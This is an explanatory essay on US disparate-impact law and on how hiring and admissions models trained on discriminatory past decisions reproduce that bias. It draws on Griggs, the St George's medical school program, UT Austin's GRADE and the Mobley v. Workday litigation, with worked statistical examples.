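# Disparate impact and machine learning in hiring and admissions: why past discrimination is hard to remove from training data

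## The disparate-impact test and how a selection model is trained

Disparate impact is disproportionate harm that a neutral practice does to a protected group. Under United States employment law, an employer can be liable for using a test, credential or scoring rule that the job does not require and that excludes one race or sex more than another, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court first recognised this liability in 1971, in a case about diplomas and aptitude tests, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991.

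A computer model now screens many job applicants before a person considers them. A developer typically builds such a model from records of earlier applicants and the employer's decisions about them, and the model then scores new applicants by how closely they resemble the ones who succeeded. Colleges can build admissions models in the same way. Some of the earlier decisions may have been discriminatory, but correcting the records before training is hard because they don't show what people would have decided without prejudice. Nobody can correct an entry without some idea of what the right entry would have been.

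The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs hiring, is older than any résumé-scoring software, but Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, regards traditional civil rights law as one of the few tools available against discriminatory automated hiring. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act in the workplace, and thinks the right question about any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

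### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII, the part of the Act that deals with employment, applies to employers with fifteen or more employees and protects five attributes: race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The most obvious violation is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a manager throws away applications from women. Such a case depends on the motive, although a court may sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment.

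Disparate impact does not require a discriminatory motive, a doctrine that comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Thirteen of the 14 black employees at Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station, a power plant in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, had sued the company. Until 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company openly discriminated by race at the plant. It employed black workers only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four all-white departments.

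Since 1955 the company had also required a high school education of anyone starting in a department other than Labor. When it gave up formal segregation in 1965, it extended this rule to workers who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965 it began requiring new employees to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, as well as the diploma, for any job outside Labor. That September it began to let existing employees without a diploma qualify for the better "inside" jobs by passing two tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test of general intelligence and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

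None of these rules mentioned race. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind them, and the Court of Appeals concluded that the company had not violated the Act, noting that it had applied the rules equally to white and black workers. The Supreme Court did not disturb the finding about purpose, but it still reversed. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In an earlier case, the EEOC had found that 58% of whites and 6% of blacks passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and Bennett. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, attributed the difference to the inferior education that the plaintiffs had received in segregated schools.

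Duke Power lost because of the gap and because it could not show that its requirements were related to the work. It had adopted them without any meaningful study. A vice president testified that the company had judged that they would generally improve the quality of the workforce. Yet white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform satisfactorily, and between July 1965 and November 1966 whites without diplomas won promotions almost exactly in proportion to their numbers. The Court held that Title VII forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" as well as overt discrimination. Good intent does not save a requirement that works as a "built-in headwind" against a minority and does not measure ability to do the job. The employer must show that the requirement is related to the job.

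Burger also wrote that neutral practices cannot stand if they "freeze" the status quo of earlier discrimination. That comes close to describing a model fitted to an employer's old decisions, which is, if anything, a more direct case than the diploma rule, since that rule reflected past discrimination indirectly, through the schools. Had Duke Power fitted a model to its own assignment records in 1965, the training data would have consisted entirely of segregated assignments. But Burger was equally firm that the Act does not entitle anyone to a job for having suffered discrimination, and that Congress outlawed preference for any group, minority or majority. Anyone who proposes to correct old records by race or sex must also account for this part of *Griggs*. The two prohibitions can conflict, as they did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after a city discarded a promotion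 test because of its racial results.

### The three steps that Congress codified

For two decades the test for disparate impact was a matter of case law, and in 1989 the justices tilted it towards employers. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce evidence of a business justification. Persuading the court that the justification failed was the plaintiff's job. Congress overrode that holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The test now stands at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), in the text that the agency publishes as the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, and it runs as follows:

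1. The complaining party must demonstrate that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact on the basis of a protected attribute.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by demonstrating that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another practice that serves the employer's need with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

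Congress defined "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. The burden of production requires a party to present evidence. The burden of persuasion requires it to convince the court, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. An employer whose validation study leaves the judge undecided about whether a hiring test is a business necessity therefore now loses on that issue, whereas under *Wards Cove* it would have won.

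The complaining party must normally identify the specific practice that causes the disparity, and pointing to an imbalanced workforce is not enough. But if the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter a good deal for a model that combines hundreds of résumé details into one score. An employer does not have to prove business necessity if it shows that the practice does not cause the disparity. Business necessity is not a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination.

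Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity". For the alternative practice, it referred courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Every step of the test is therefore open to dispute, and the executive branch has recently sided with employers. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, would require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It would also limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, the opinion has no binding legal force and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims.

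### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a difference in outcomes must be to count as disparate impact. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags any group whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978.

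Suppose 50 men and 30 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews 20 of the men and 9 of the women. The selection rate is 20/50, or 40%, for men and 9/30, or 30%, for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which is under 0.80, so the rule flags the procedure. If the employer had interviewed one more woman, the women's rate would have been 10/30 and the ratio about 0.83, so the rule would not have flagged it.

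The 80% threshold is not a measure of discrimination, since the result of one interview can move the ratio across it. The ratio can also stay above 80% when chance would almost never produce the gap. If an employer with 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women, the ratio is 0.90, but the gap is about seven times its standard error. The rule is a guideline for deciding which procedures deserve a closer look. The legal question under the statute is whether the practice causes a disparate impact, and a plaintiff can win or lose on that question with a ratio above or below 80%.

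The Guidelines cover much more than paper tests, and the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) discussed adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, in software, algorithms and artificial intelligence used to select workers. But the Guidelines' future is doubtful. The Office of Legal Counsel considers their requirements for validating a selection procedure unlawful, and the federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations effective 31 July 2026, as NT Lakis (2026) reported. The EEOC's plan to rescind its part of the Guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda, as summarised by the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would remove the EEOC's endorsement of the 80% figure but leave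 the three steps in place, since only Congress can repeal them.

### Admissions and Title VI

Title VII applies to employment, not college admissions. Title VI of the same Act forbids discrimination on the ground of race, colour or national origin in any programme or activity that receives federal financial assistance. Most colleges receive federal money in some form, so Title VI covers their admissions decisions. A separate statute, Title IX, deals with sex discrimination in education.

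Title VI has no equivalent of the three steps. Its text contains no reference to effects, and federal agencies introduced disparate impact through the regulations they wrote to carry it out. The model regulations of 1964, which the Justice Department adopted for its own funding in 1966, barred recipients from using criteria that "have the effect of" subjecting people to discrimination. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce such rules. It assumed, without deciding, that the rules were valid, but it treated as beyond dispute that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. After that, a rejected applicant could sue under Title VI only for disparate treatment, and a complaint about effects could proceed only if a federal agency chose to pursue it.

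In a final rule effective 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. The change was in line with an executive order of April 2025 that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The department reasoned that Title VI does not authorise rules against unintentional effects. It also argued that the risk of liability pushes institutions to consider race to even out their results, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection generally forbids.

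That rule covered only institutions that the Justice Department funds. For admissions, the more important change came on 24 July 2026, when the U.S. Department of Education (2026) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) reported in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* that the department skipped the usual public comment period, which civil rights groups called improper. In *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) expected a court challenge and pointed out that state civil rights laws remain in force, as does Title VII for a school's own employees.

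An applicant who suspects that a college's scoring model repeats old discrimination therefore has little to gain from a federal complaint based only on its effects. The three-step test matters mainly for hiring, but the problem with the data is the same in hiring and admissions.

### Features, labels, training and testing

A firm that wants to score résumés for a sales job might train a model on 1,000 old applications. The developer first turns each application into a row of numbers called features, which are the model's inputs. One feature might be years of experience, and another might be 1 if the applicant has a degree and 0 if not. Each row also needs a label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Here the label is 1 if the firm hired the applicant and 0 if it rejected them.

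Choosing the label a model will predict requires judgment. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained to the EEOC that a computer cannot simply look up who is a "good" employee. Someone has to define "good" as a measurable quantity, and some definitions can disadvantage protected groups more than others. Our imagined firm might have preferred to predict sales, but it has sales figures only for the people it hired.

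A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a starting constant, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the constant is −2, each year of experience has a weight of 0.3, and a degree has a weight of 1. An applicant with five years' experience and a degree gets z = −2 + 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and a score of about 0.62. Without the degree, z is −0.5 and the score is about 0.38. The developer interprets the score as the estimated probability that the firm would have hired the applicant.

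To train the model, the computer looks for weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. It starts with arbitrary weights, scores a past applicant, and compares the score with the firm's decision. If the firm rejected the applicant who scored 0.62, the score was too high by 0.62. The computer then lowers each weight in proportion to that error times the applicant's value for the feature. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on a degree drops from 1 to about 0.994 and the weight on experience from 0.3 to about 0.269. If the firm had hired the applicant, both weights would have gone up. The computer repeats this over all the records, many times, until the total error stops falling. Larger models have many more weights, but developers commonly train them by the same kind of repeated correction.

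Training sets the model's weights from the labels, and nobody tells the computer which features ought to matter. If a manager rejected an applicant out of prejudice, training adjusts the weights just as it would for a fair rejection. Barocas and Selbst write that the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

A model with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so developers test it on records it has not seen. The firm might train on 800 applications and hold out the other 200. If the model correctly predicts the firm's decision for 170 of those 200, its held-out accuracy is 85%. This test can show whether the model has learned a pattern that carries over to new applications, but not whether the pattern is fair, because the same managers supplied the labels for both sets.

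The recorded label is the outcome in the file, "hired" or "rejected". The true label is the outcome that a decision free of discrimination would have produced, and no file contains it. A recorded label is tainted if discrimination made it differ from the true label. Suppose a manager rejected one of the 200 held-out applicants because she is a woman. Accuracy is measured against the recorded label, so rejecting her counts as correct and hiring her counts as wrong.

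After the model scores applicants, the firm still has to choose a cut-off, and the disparate-impact test applies to the resulting selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. If 40 men and 34 women score above 0.5, a cut-off at 0.5 gives a ratio of women's to men's selection rates of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. If 20 men and 12 women score above 0.7, raising the cut-off to 0.7 lowers the ratio to 0.60, which fails, even though the model is unchanged.

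### The claim about tainted data

Barocas and Selbst considered the legal test and the training method together in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), which the *California Law Review* published in 2016. They thought disparate-impact doctrine offered the best hope for people whom such models harm unintentionally, but not a very good one, because an employer can defend a practice that predicts job outcomes, and these models are designed to find predictive correlations. They also wrote that where the data result from past intentional discrimination, developers will frequently find "no obvious method" of adjusting the old records to remove its effects. They expected that altering a model's results afterwards would lead to legal and political disputes.

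The claim about taint applies to records that past intentional discrimination has distorted, not to records that accurately reflect an unequal society. It leaves open the possibility of removing the taint, since "frequently" allows for exceptions and a method that is not obvious may still work. Computer scientists have proposed several methods, including changing some of the recorded labels, giving some records more weight than others, and transforming the features so that they no longer reveal race or sex. Whether any of them removes the taint depends on what the developer can know about the true labels from a file that contains only the recorded ones.

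## How past discrimination enters the training data

Past discrimination can enter a training file by at least five routes:

1. Tainted hiring or admission labels. The people who made the earlier decisions rejected some applicants because of race or sex, and those rejections look like any others in the file.
2. Tainted performance ratings. The developer trains the model to predict supervisors' ratings of employees, and some supervisors marked people down out of prejudice.
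3. Missing people. The employer never hired them, so it has no record of their work, or they expected a refusal and never applied.
4. Features shaped by earlier discrimination. An applicant's job titles and pay may be accurate and still reflect how a previous employer treated her.
5. A badly chosen target. The developer picks an outcome that is easy to measure but puts one group at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with the job.

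Discrimination in admission labels is unusually well documented at one London medical school, because the school wrote a computer program that reproduced its selectors' habits and a public body later investigated it.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

About 2,000 people a year applied to St George's for some 150 places. The school interviewed roughly a quarter of them and made offers to about 70% of those interviewed, so most rejections came at the first reading of the forms. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, who was also an assessor, wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how the assessors screened applicants and then wrote a program to mimic the assessors' screening.

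In *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported that Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Administrators took this as proof that it could replace the human selectors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. Franglen worked out the rules by hand, whereas a developer today would use an automatic training procedure. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) nevertheless calls the old admission files the program's training data, which seems fair, since both methods adjust a scoring formula until it agrees with past decisions.

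The application form had no question about race, but the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race discrimination law, found that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points and that being a woman worsened it by three on average. Collier (2020), a senior lecturer at the school, describes the effect in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*. In November 1986, Collier asked William Evans, an administrator who was entering applications, to enter the same candidate first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score on screen changed from 19 to 37, and Evans explained that the man would get an interview and the woman would not. IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as deductions, but on Collier's account a higher score was worse, and the difference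 of 18 matches the Commission's 15 plus 3.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their race or sex.

The school had missed earlier chances to stop it. Evans raised concerns in 1984, but a manager told him to keep them confidential. Staff who reviewed the program noticed that it gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules would make only a marginal difference and came from data on earlier admissions, but that data was the source of the discrimination.

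The make-up of the student body also hid the problem at the screening stage. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains that many non-Caucasian students had got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. Clearing accounted for 37% of non-Caucasian entrants, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants.

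Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Franglen had tested only how closely the program copied the panel.

### The managers example

Nobody can now know exactly which St George's decisions a fair panel would have made differently. An invented set of records avoids this problem because its author can specify the correct decisions.

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for the same kind of job, and 400 of each were qualified. Its managers hired all 400 qualified men but only 200 of the qualified women, rejecting the other 200 because they were women. They hired no unqualified applicants.

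| Applicants | Number | True label | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 400 | Hired | Hired |
| Qualified women whom the managers hired | 200 | Hired | Hired |
| Qualified women whom the managers rejected | 200 | Hired | Rejected |
| Unqualified men | 600 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Unqualified women | 600 | Rejected | Rejected |

The true labels contain 800 hires, but the recorded labels contain 600. The 200 tainted labels, a tenth of the file, all belong to women. A developer would see only the recorded labels, with 400 men and 200 women hired.

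Suppose a developer trains a model on this file, and the features distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones and women from men. The file doesn't need a column for sex, because details such as attendance at a women's college can act as a proxy. Every qualified man is labelled "hired", so training pushes the scores of qualified men towards 1. Among qualified women, the 200 who were hired push the score up and the 200 who were rejected push it down. These pushes cancel out at a score of 0.5, where the errors for the two groups are equal and opposite. The scores of unqualified applicants fall towards 0.

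The next year an identical group of 2,000 people applies, and the company fills 600 vacancies in order of score. The 400 qualified men score highest, which leaves 200 places for the 400 qualified women, who all have the same score. The company therefore hires 400 men and 200 women, just as the managers did. If it had only 400 vacancies, it would hire no women.

A model that treated the sexes alike would fit these records less well. It would have to give all 800 qualified applicants the same score, and the best single score is 600/800, or 0.75. Developers commonly measure fit by log loss, which is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the recorded outcomes. A lower total means a better fit. For the equal-treatment model the total is 600 × 0.288 + 200 × 1.386, or about 450. The model that scores qualified women at 0.5 has a total of 400 ×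 0.693, or about 277, since it makes almost no error on anyone else. Training reduces the total, so it leads to the model that scores qualified women below qualified men, even if the developer holds no view about women.

On held-out records of the same kind, a model that perfectly reproduced the managers' decisions would be 100% accurate. A fair process would hire all 800 qualified applicants and match only 1,800 of the 2,000 recorded labels, or 90%.

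### A suspected case: GRADE

We assumed discrimination in the managers example, and the Commission could see it in the scoring rules at St George's. The evidence is much less clear for GRADE, a model that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used in PhD admissions between 2013 and 2019. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained it on 1,467 past applications, each labeled "admitted" or "rejected". It was a weighted model of the kind described earlier, with an added penalty that set all but 58 of its 427 weights to zero. At least one person still looked at every file, but reviewers had to read only the middle-ranked ones in full and could simply check the model's score for the rest.

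When Waters and Miikkulainen included gender, ethnicity and national origin as candidate features, the model gave all three zero weight. They concluded that the department admitted people on academic merit. The result is evidence against a large, direct penalty like the one at St George's. But the regularization penalty used in training removes any feature that does not improve the predictions enough, and a feature may fail to do so because others already contain the same information.

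One of GRADE's most heavily weighted features was the past admission record of the applicant's last school, expressed as log odds, the natural logarithm of admissions divided by rejections. Suppose the committee had admitted 2 of 20 applicants from a women's college when a fair committee would have admitted 4. The log odds would be ln(2/18), about −2.2, instead of ln(4/16), about −1.4. GRADE would then use the lower figure for every later applicant from that college, whatever her own record. GRADE adjusted these figures for schools with few applicants, which would narrow the gap somewhat. An old rejection could therefore affect the model both as a label and as part of a feature.

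Critics interviewed by Inside Higher Ed worried about women's colleges and historically black universities for this reason. They also pointed to recommendation letters, whose writers are more likely to call a female student "caring" than "assertive". But the critics did not show that the committee had discriminated. Manish Raghavan, a Cornell researcher on algorithmic bias, was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how scores differed between groups. An audit could have revealed a gap, but showing that prejudice caused it would have required further evidence.

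The university gave two explanations for dropping GRADE. In a December 2020 tweet quoted in the AI Incident Database, the department cited the potential to encode bias. The Graduate School told Texas Standard that the system had become difficult to maintain.

Waters and Miikkulainen expected the model to improve as each year's decisions added new labels, but a later version trained on those decisions would have learned partly from its predecessor's scores. In 2013, reviewers gave 362 of the 588 files only a quick check, and Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that seeing an algorithm's verdict first inevitably biases the reader.

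### Ratings, missing people, features and targets

An employer that distrusts its old hiring decisions might instead train a model on how well people did on the job. That helps only if the measure of performance is sound. Suppose 50 men and 50 women sell equally well, but their supervisor rates 30 of the men and 20 of the women as "good". A model trained on the ratings will tend to score female applicants lower. Sales figures would be better, unless the supervisor also gave the women poorer territories. In that case, even accurate figures wouldn't show how much the women would have sold if they had been treated fairly. In the slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas lists the need to know how someone would have performed in non-discriminatory circumstances among the difficulties with tainted examples.

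Employers also have performance data only for the people they hired, a problem known as selective labels. Other people are missing from the file altogether because they saw no point in applying. A file of Duke Power's applicants for jobs outside the Labor Department before July 1965 would presumably have contained few black workers, no matter how many could have done the work. If a group accounts for only 50 of 1,000 records, a model can be badly wrong about that group and still have a low total error.

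Gaps of this kind can arise even when no one is prejudiced. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas describes researcher Kate Crawford's example of Street Bump, an app that detected potholes in Boston from the jolts residents' smartphones registered as they drove. Residents of poorer districts probably had fewer smartphones and so would have sent fewer reports. A city that planned repairs from those reports would have neglected those districts, even though every report was correct. An employer that finds most of its applicants through its current staff may have a similar gap in its files.

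Features can pass on discrimination that happened somewhere else. Suppose a man and a woman did the same work for previous employers, but he earned $60,000 and she earned $54,000 because her employer underpaid women. If a model adds 0.05 to the total *z* for each $1,000 of previous pay, her salary puts her 0.3 behind him. If he would score 0.50, she would score about 0.43. The new employer may never have underpaid anyone, and the salary on her form is correct. Job titles can have the same effect if a company promoted men to "manager" and left women doing the same work as "assistants". The diploma rule in *Griggs* is another example.

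A badly chosen target can cause harm even when the labels and features are accurate. Lowry and Macpherson thought selectors might turn women away because they expected them to want time off for family reasons, and argued that hospitals should provide crèches instead. Suppose a hospital trained a model to predict which doctors would work ten years without a break. Doctors who had taken maternity leave would count as failures, so the model would score women lower for reasons unrelated to how well they treat patients, even though no selector had expressed an opinion about women. The hospital could fix this by predicting something else, such as clinical performance, if it could measure that fairly.

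### Whose discrimination it was

In the online law journal Jotwell, a review of Barocas and Selbst's article describes almost every interesting dataset as tainted by the effects of past discrimination. "Tainted" can cover both a record that is wrong because the employer's own managers discriminated and a record that accurately describes someone whom others treated badly, but the difference between them matters in practice.

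The employer's own decision makers produce tainted hiring labels and ratings, sometimes deliberately and sometimes through bias they did not notice. A fair decision would have produced a different label in each case, so it makes sense to try to correct the file if anyone can find out which entries to change. Some victims may also be identifiable. St George's tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

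Pay, job titles and schooling usually reflect discrimination by other employers or by society. A salary shaped by discrimination can still be recorded correctly, so replacing it with an invented one would not fix an error. The employer can instead stop using the feature, look for a more direct measure of ability, or give the applicant a chance to show what she can do. People may be missing from the data because the employer drove applicants away or because it recruits in a town whose schools never trained them. In both cases the employer needs new applicants and new data, because correcting existing records will not add them. The developer chooses the target, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict, and can change a bad one.

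Barocas connects these differences to two ideas of fairness. Objections to prejudice and error rest on procedural fairness, the principle that each person should get an unbiased decision. Objections to a system that perpetuates inequality without prejudice or error rest on distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out its benefits. Barocas expected the two ideas to call for very different policies. In the managers example, giving the 200 rejected women their true labels could satisfy someone who cares only about procedure. But correcting the employer's past decisions would not address why an applicant from a segregated school had no diploma, which would also matter to someone who cares about distribution.

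## How the disparate-impact test judges a model trained on tainted decisions

In the managers example, the trained model leads the company to hire 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.50. A qualified woman the company rejected could challenge that result without proving what any manager thought. With one employer, one model and a complete list of applicants by sex, she could quickly show the gap and its cause. The two sides would then argue over whether business necessity justified using the model and, if the company won on that, whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

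Real cases are harder because the employer has often bought the model from a vendor, and no single party holds all the data. The evidence about job-relatedness and alternatives may also come from the people whose decisions tainted the labels.

### A vendor's model as the "particular practice"

Since 2017 Derek Mobley has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a large supplier of human resources software. He says all of them turned him down. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), this is the first proposed class action to broadly challenge the algorithms behind such software.

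The employers that rejected Mobley were Workday's customers. But the federal employment statutes count an employer's agent as an employer, and Judge Rita Lin relied on that definition in 2024 when she refused to dismiss the case against Workday. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats her reasoning. Customers had allegedly delegated a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools, and the software was "participating in the decision-making process" instead of applying the employers' criteria by rote. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, whose maker would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the older ones.

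A model trained on an employer's old decisions falls between these two cases. The employer's managers supplied the pattern and the vendor's training procedure turned it into a score, though the employer never wrote down a rule against women or older people. Mobley's complaint alleges a very similar process, in which one feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend them less often. Workday's lawyers replied that the Connector only connects to other companies' tools, but they offered no evidence for this at the time. Lin deferred the question of how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's own algorithms.

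In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, in which people with similar claims may opt in to one lawsuit. The claim rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. The standard at this preliminary stage is low, and meeting it only means that the court notifies people who might want to join. Workday objected that there was no common practice, since each customer decides whether to turn the features on and the Connector's effect would depend on who already worked there. Lin found a "unified policy" in the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She reasoned that in nearly every large disparate-impact case, some divisions of a company show more of an effect than others, and plaintiffs can still prove the net effect with statistics.

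Pooled statistics can mislead. Suppose one employer's openings attract 800 younger and 200 older applicants, and the software recommends 60% of each age group. Another employer's openings attract 200 younger and 800 older applicants, and the software recommends 20% of each. The recommendation rates don't differ by age at either employer. Across both employers, however, the software recommends 520 of 1,000 younger applicants and 280 of 1,000 older ones, so the rate for older applicants is 0.54 times the rate for younger ones. An analyst therefore has to compare people who applied for the same opening before combining the results, which requires detailed records from every employer.

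### The missing data

A plaintiff would ideally know who applied for each opening, which group each applicant belonged to, what score the software gave and whether the employer acted on it. In 2025 Lin expected Workday to be able to retrieve much of this, because its contracts let it access customers' applicant data under a court order. A year later Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler concluded that the clause did not give Workday "control" of the data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Some of the third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday.

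Beeler also refused to order Workday to hand over the data from its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected both, even though Workday advertises in a fact sheet that it tests for bias. In an earlier dispute, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had accepted Workday's statement that certain data on group membership that the plaintiff wanted did not exist. Beeler did order Workday to produce the demographic reports it files with the government about its workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire, so the reports could help show whether it knew of any disparity.

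The plaintiffs have so far gained more from rulings on the law than from the evidence. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin held that the age statute lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point, according to the case summaries in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She has also let the plaintiffs argue that the software relies on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications. That would be a better answer to a claim of disparate treatment than to one of disparate impact, because an employment gap can be both a fact about someone's experience and a sign of illness.

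The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups. They have requested a class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026), which normally includes everyone who fits the definition without requiring them to opt in. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The court has made no findings on Workday's arguments in them.

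Workday argues first that there is no single practice. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them for itself. Because the Assessment Connector is not among the three, the case may decide less about models that copy an employer's past decisions than the complaint suggested.

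On causation, Workday argues that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective. If that is right, it is a serious problem for the collective, because Lin defined its members as people who had been scored. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because applicants may not notice even a large drop in their chances. Suppose 50 younger and 50 older people apply for ten jobs. The employer would hire five from each group without the software, but hires eight younger people and two older ones with it. The software has cut the older applicants' chances by more than half, but their rejection rate has risen only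 from 90% to 96%, a difference few of them could detect from their own experience.

Workday's third argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in the lawsuit does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs carry the burden of proof at this step, so the missing ages hurt their case, even though they do not show that the software treats age groups alike. Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years to estimate age when deciding whom to notify. An analyst could try the same method to estimate selection rates, though people who studied late or left the year off their applications would introduce some error. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

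### Validation and criterion contamination

If a plaintiff gets past the first step, the employer usually relies on validation, which means evidence that a selection procedure's results are related to job performance. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, whose definitions the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, recognise three kinds. Criterion-related validity is statistical evidence that the scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour. Content validity means that the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means that it measures a characteristic, such as patience, that is important for success in the job. A score that combines hundreds of résumé details rarely resembles the work or measures an identifiable trait, so an employer will generally have to rely on criterion-related validity.

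In such a study, the employer chooses a measure of success, called the criterion, and calculates how it correlates with the scores of a group of workers. The correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Under the Guidelines, a correlation is generally acceptable if it is significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time.

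When the score and the criterion are both yes-or-no, the formula is

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where *a* counts the people who are "yes" on both, *b* those who are "yes" on the score only, *c* those who are "yes" on the criterion only, and *d* those who are "no" on both.

If a study of the managers example uses the recorded labels as the criterion, a model that copies the managers exactly has a correlation of 1. A fair model, which would hire all 800 qualified applicants, agrees with the managers on 600 hires and 1,200 rejections and hires 200 women whom they rejected. Its correlation is 720,000/898,000, or about 0.80, so the discriminatory model does better in the study than the fair one. If the company could use the true labels, the fair model would have a correlation of 1 and the discriminatory model about 0.80. The Guidelines' definition rules out this study, because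 getting hired is not work behaviour. An employer that trained its model on hiring decisions still has to show that the scores predict something about the work.

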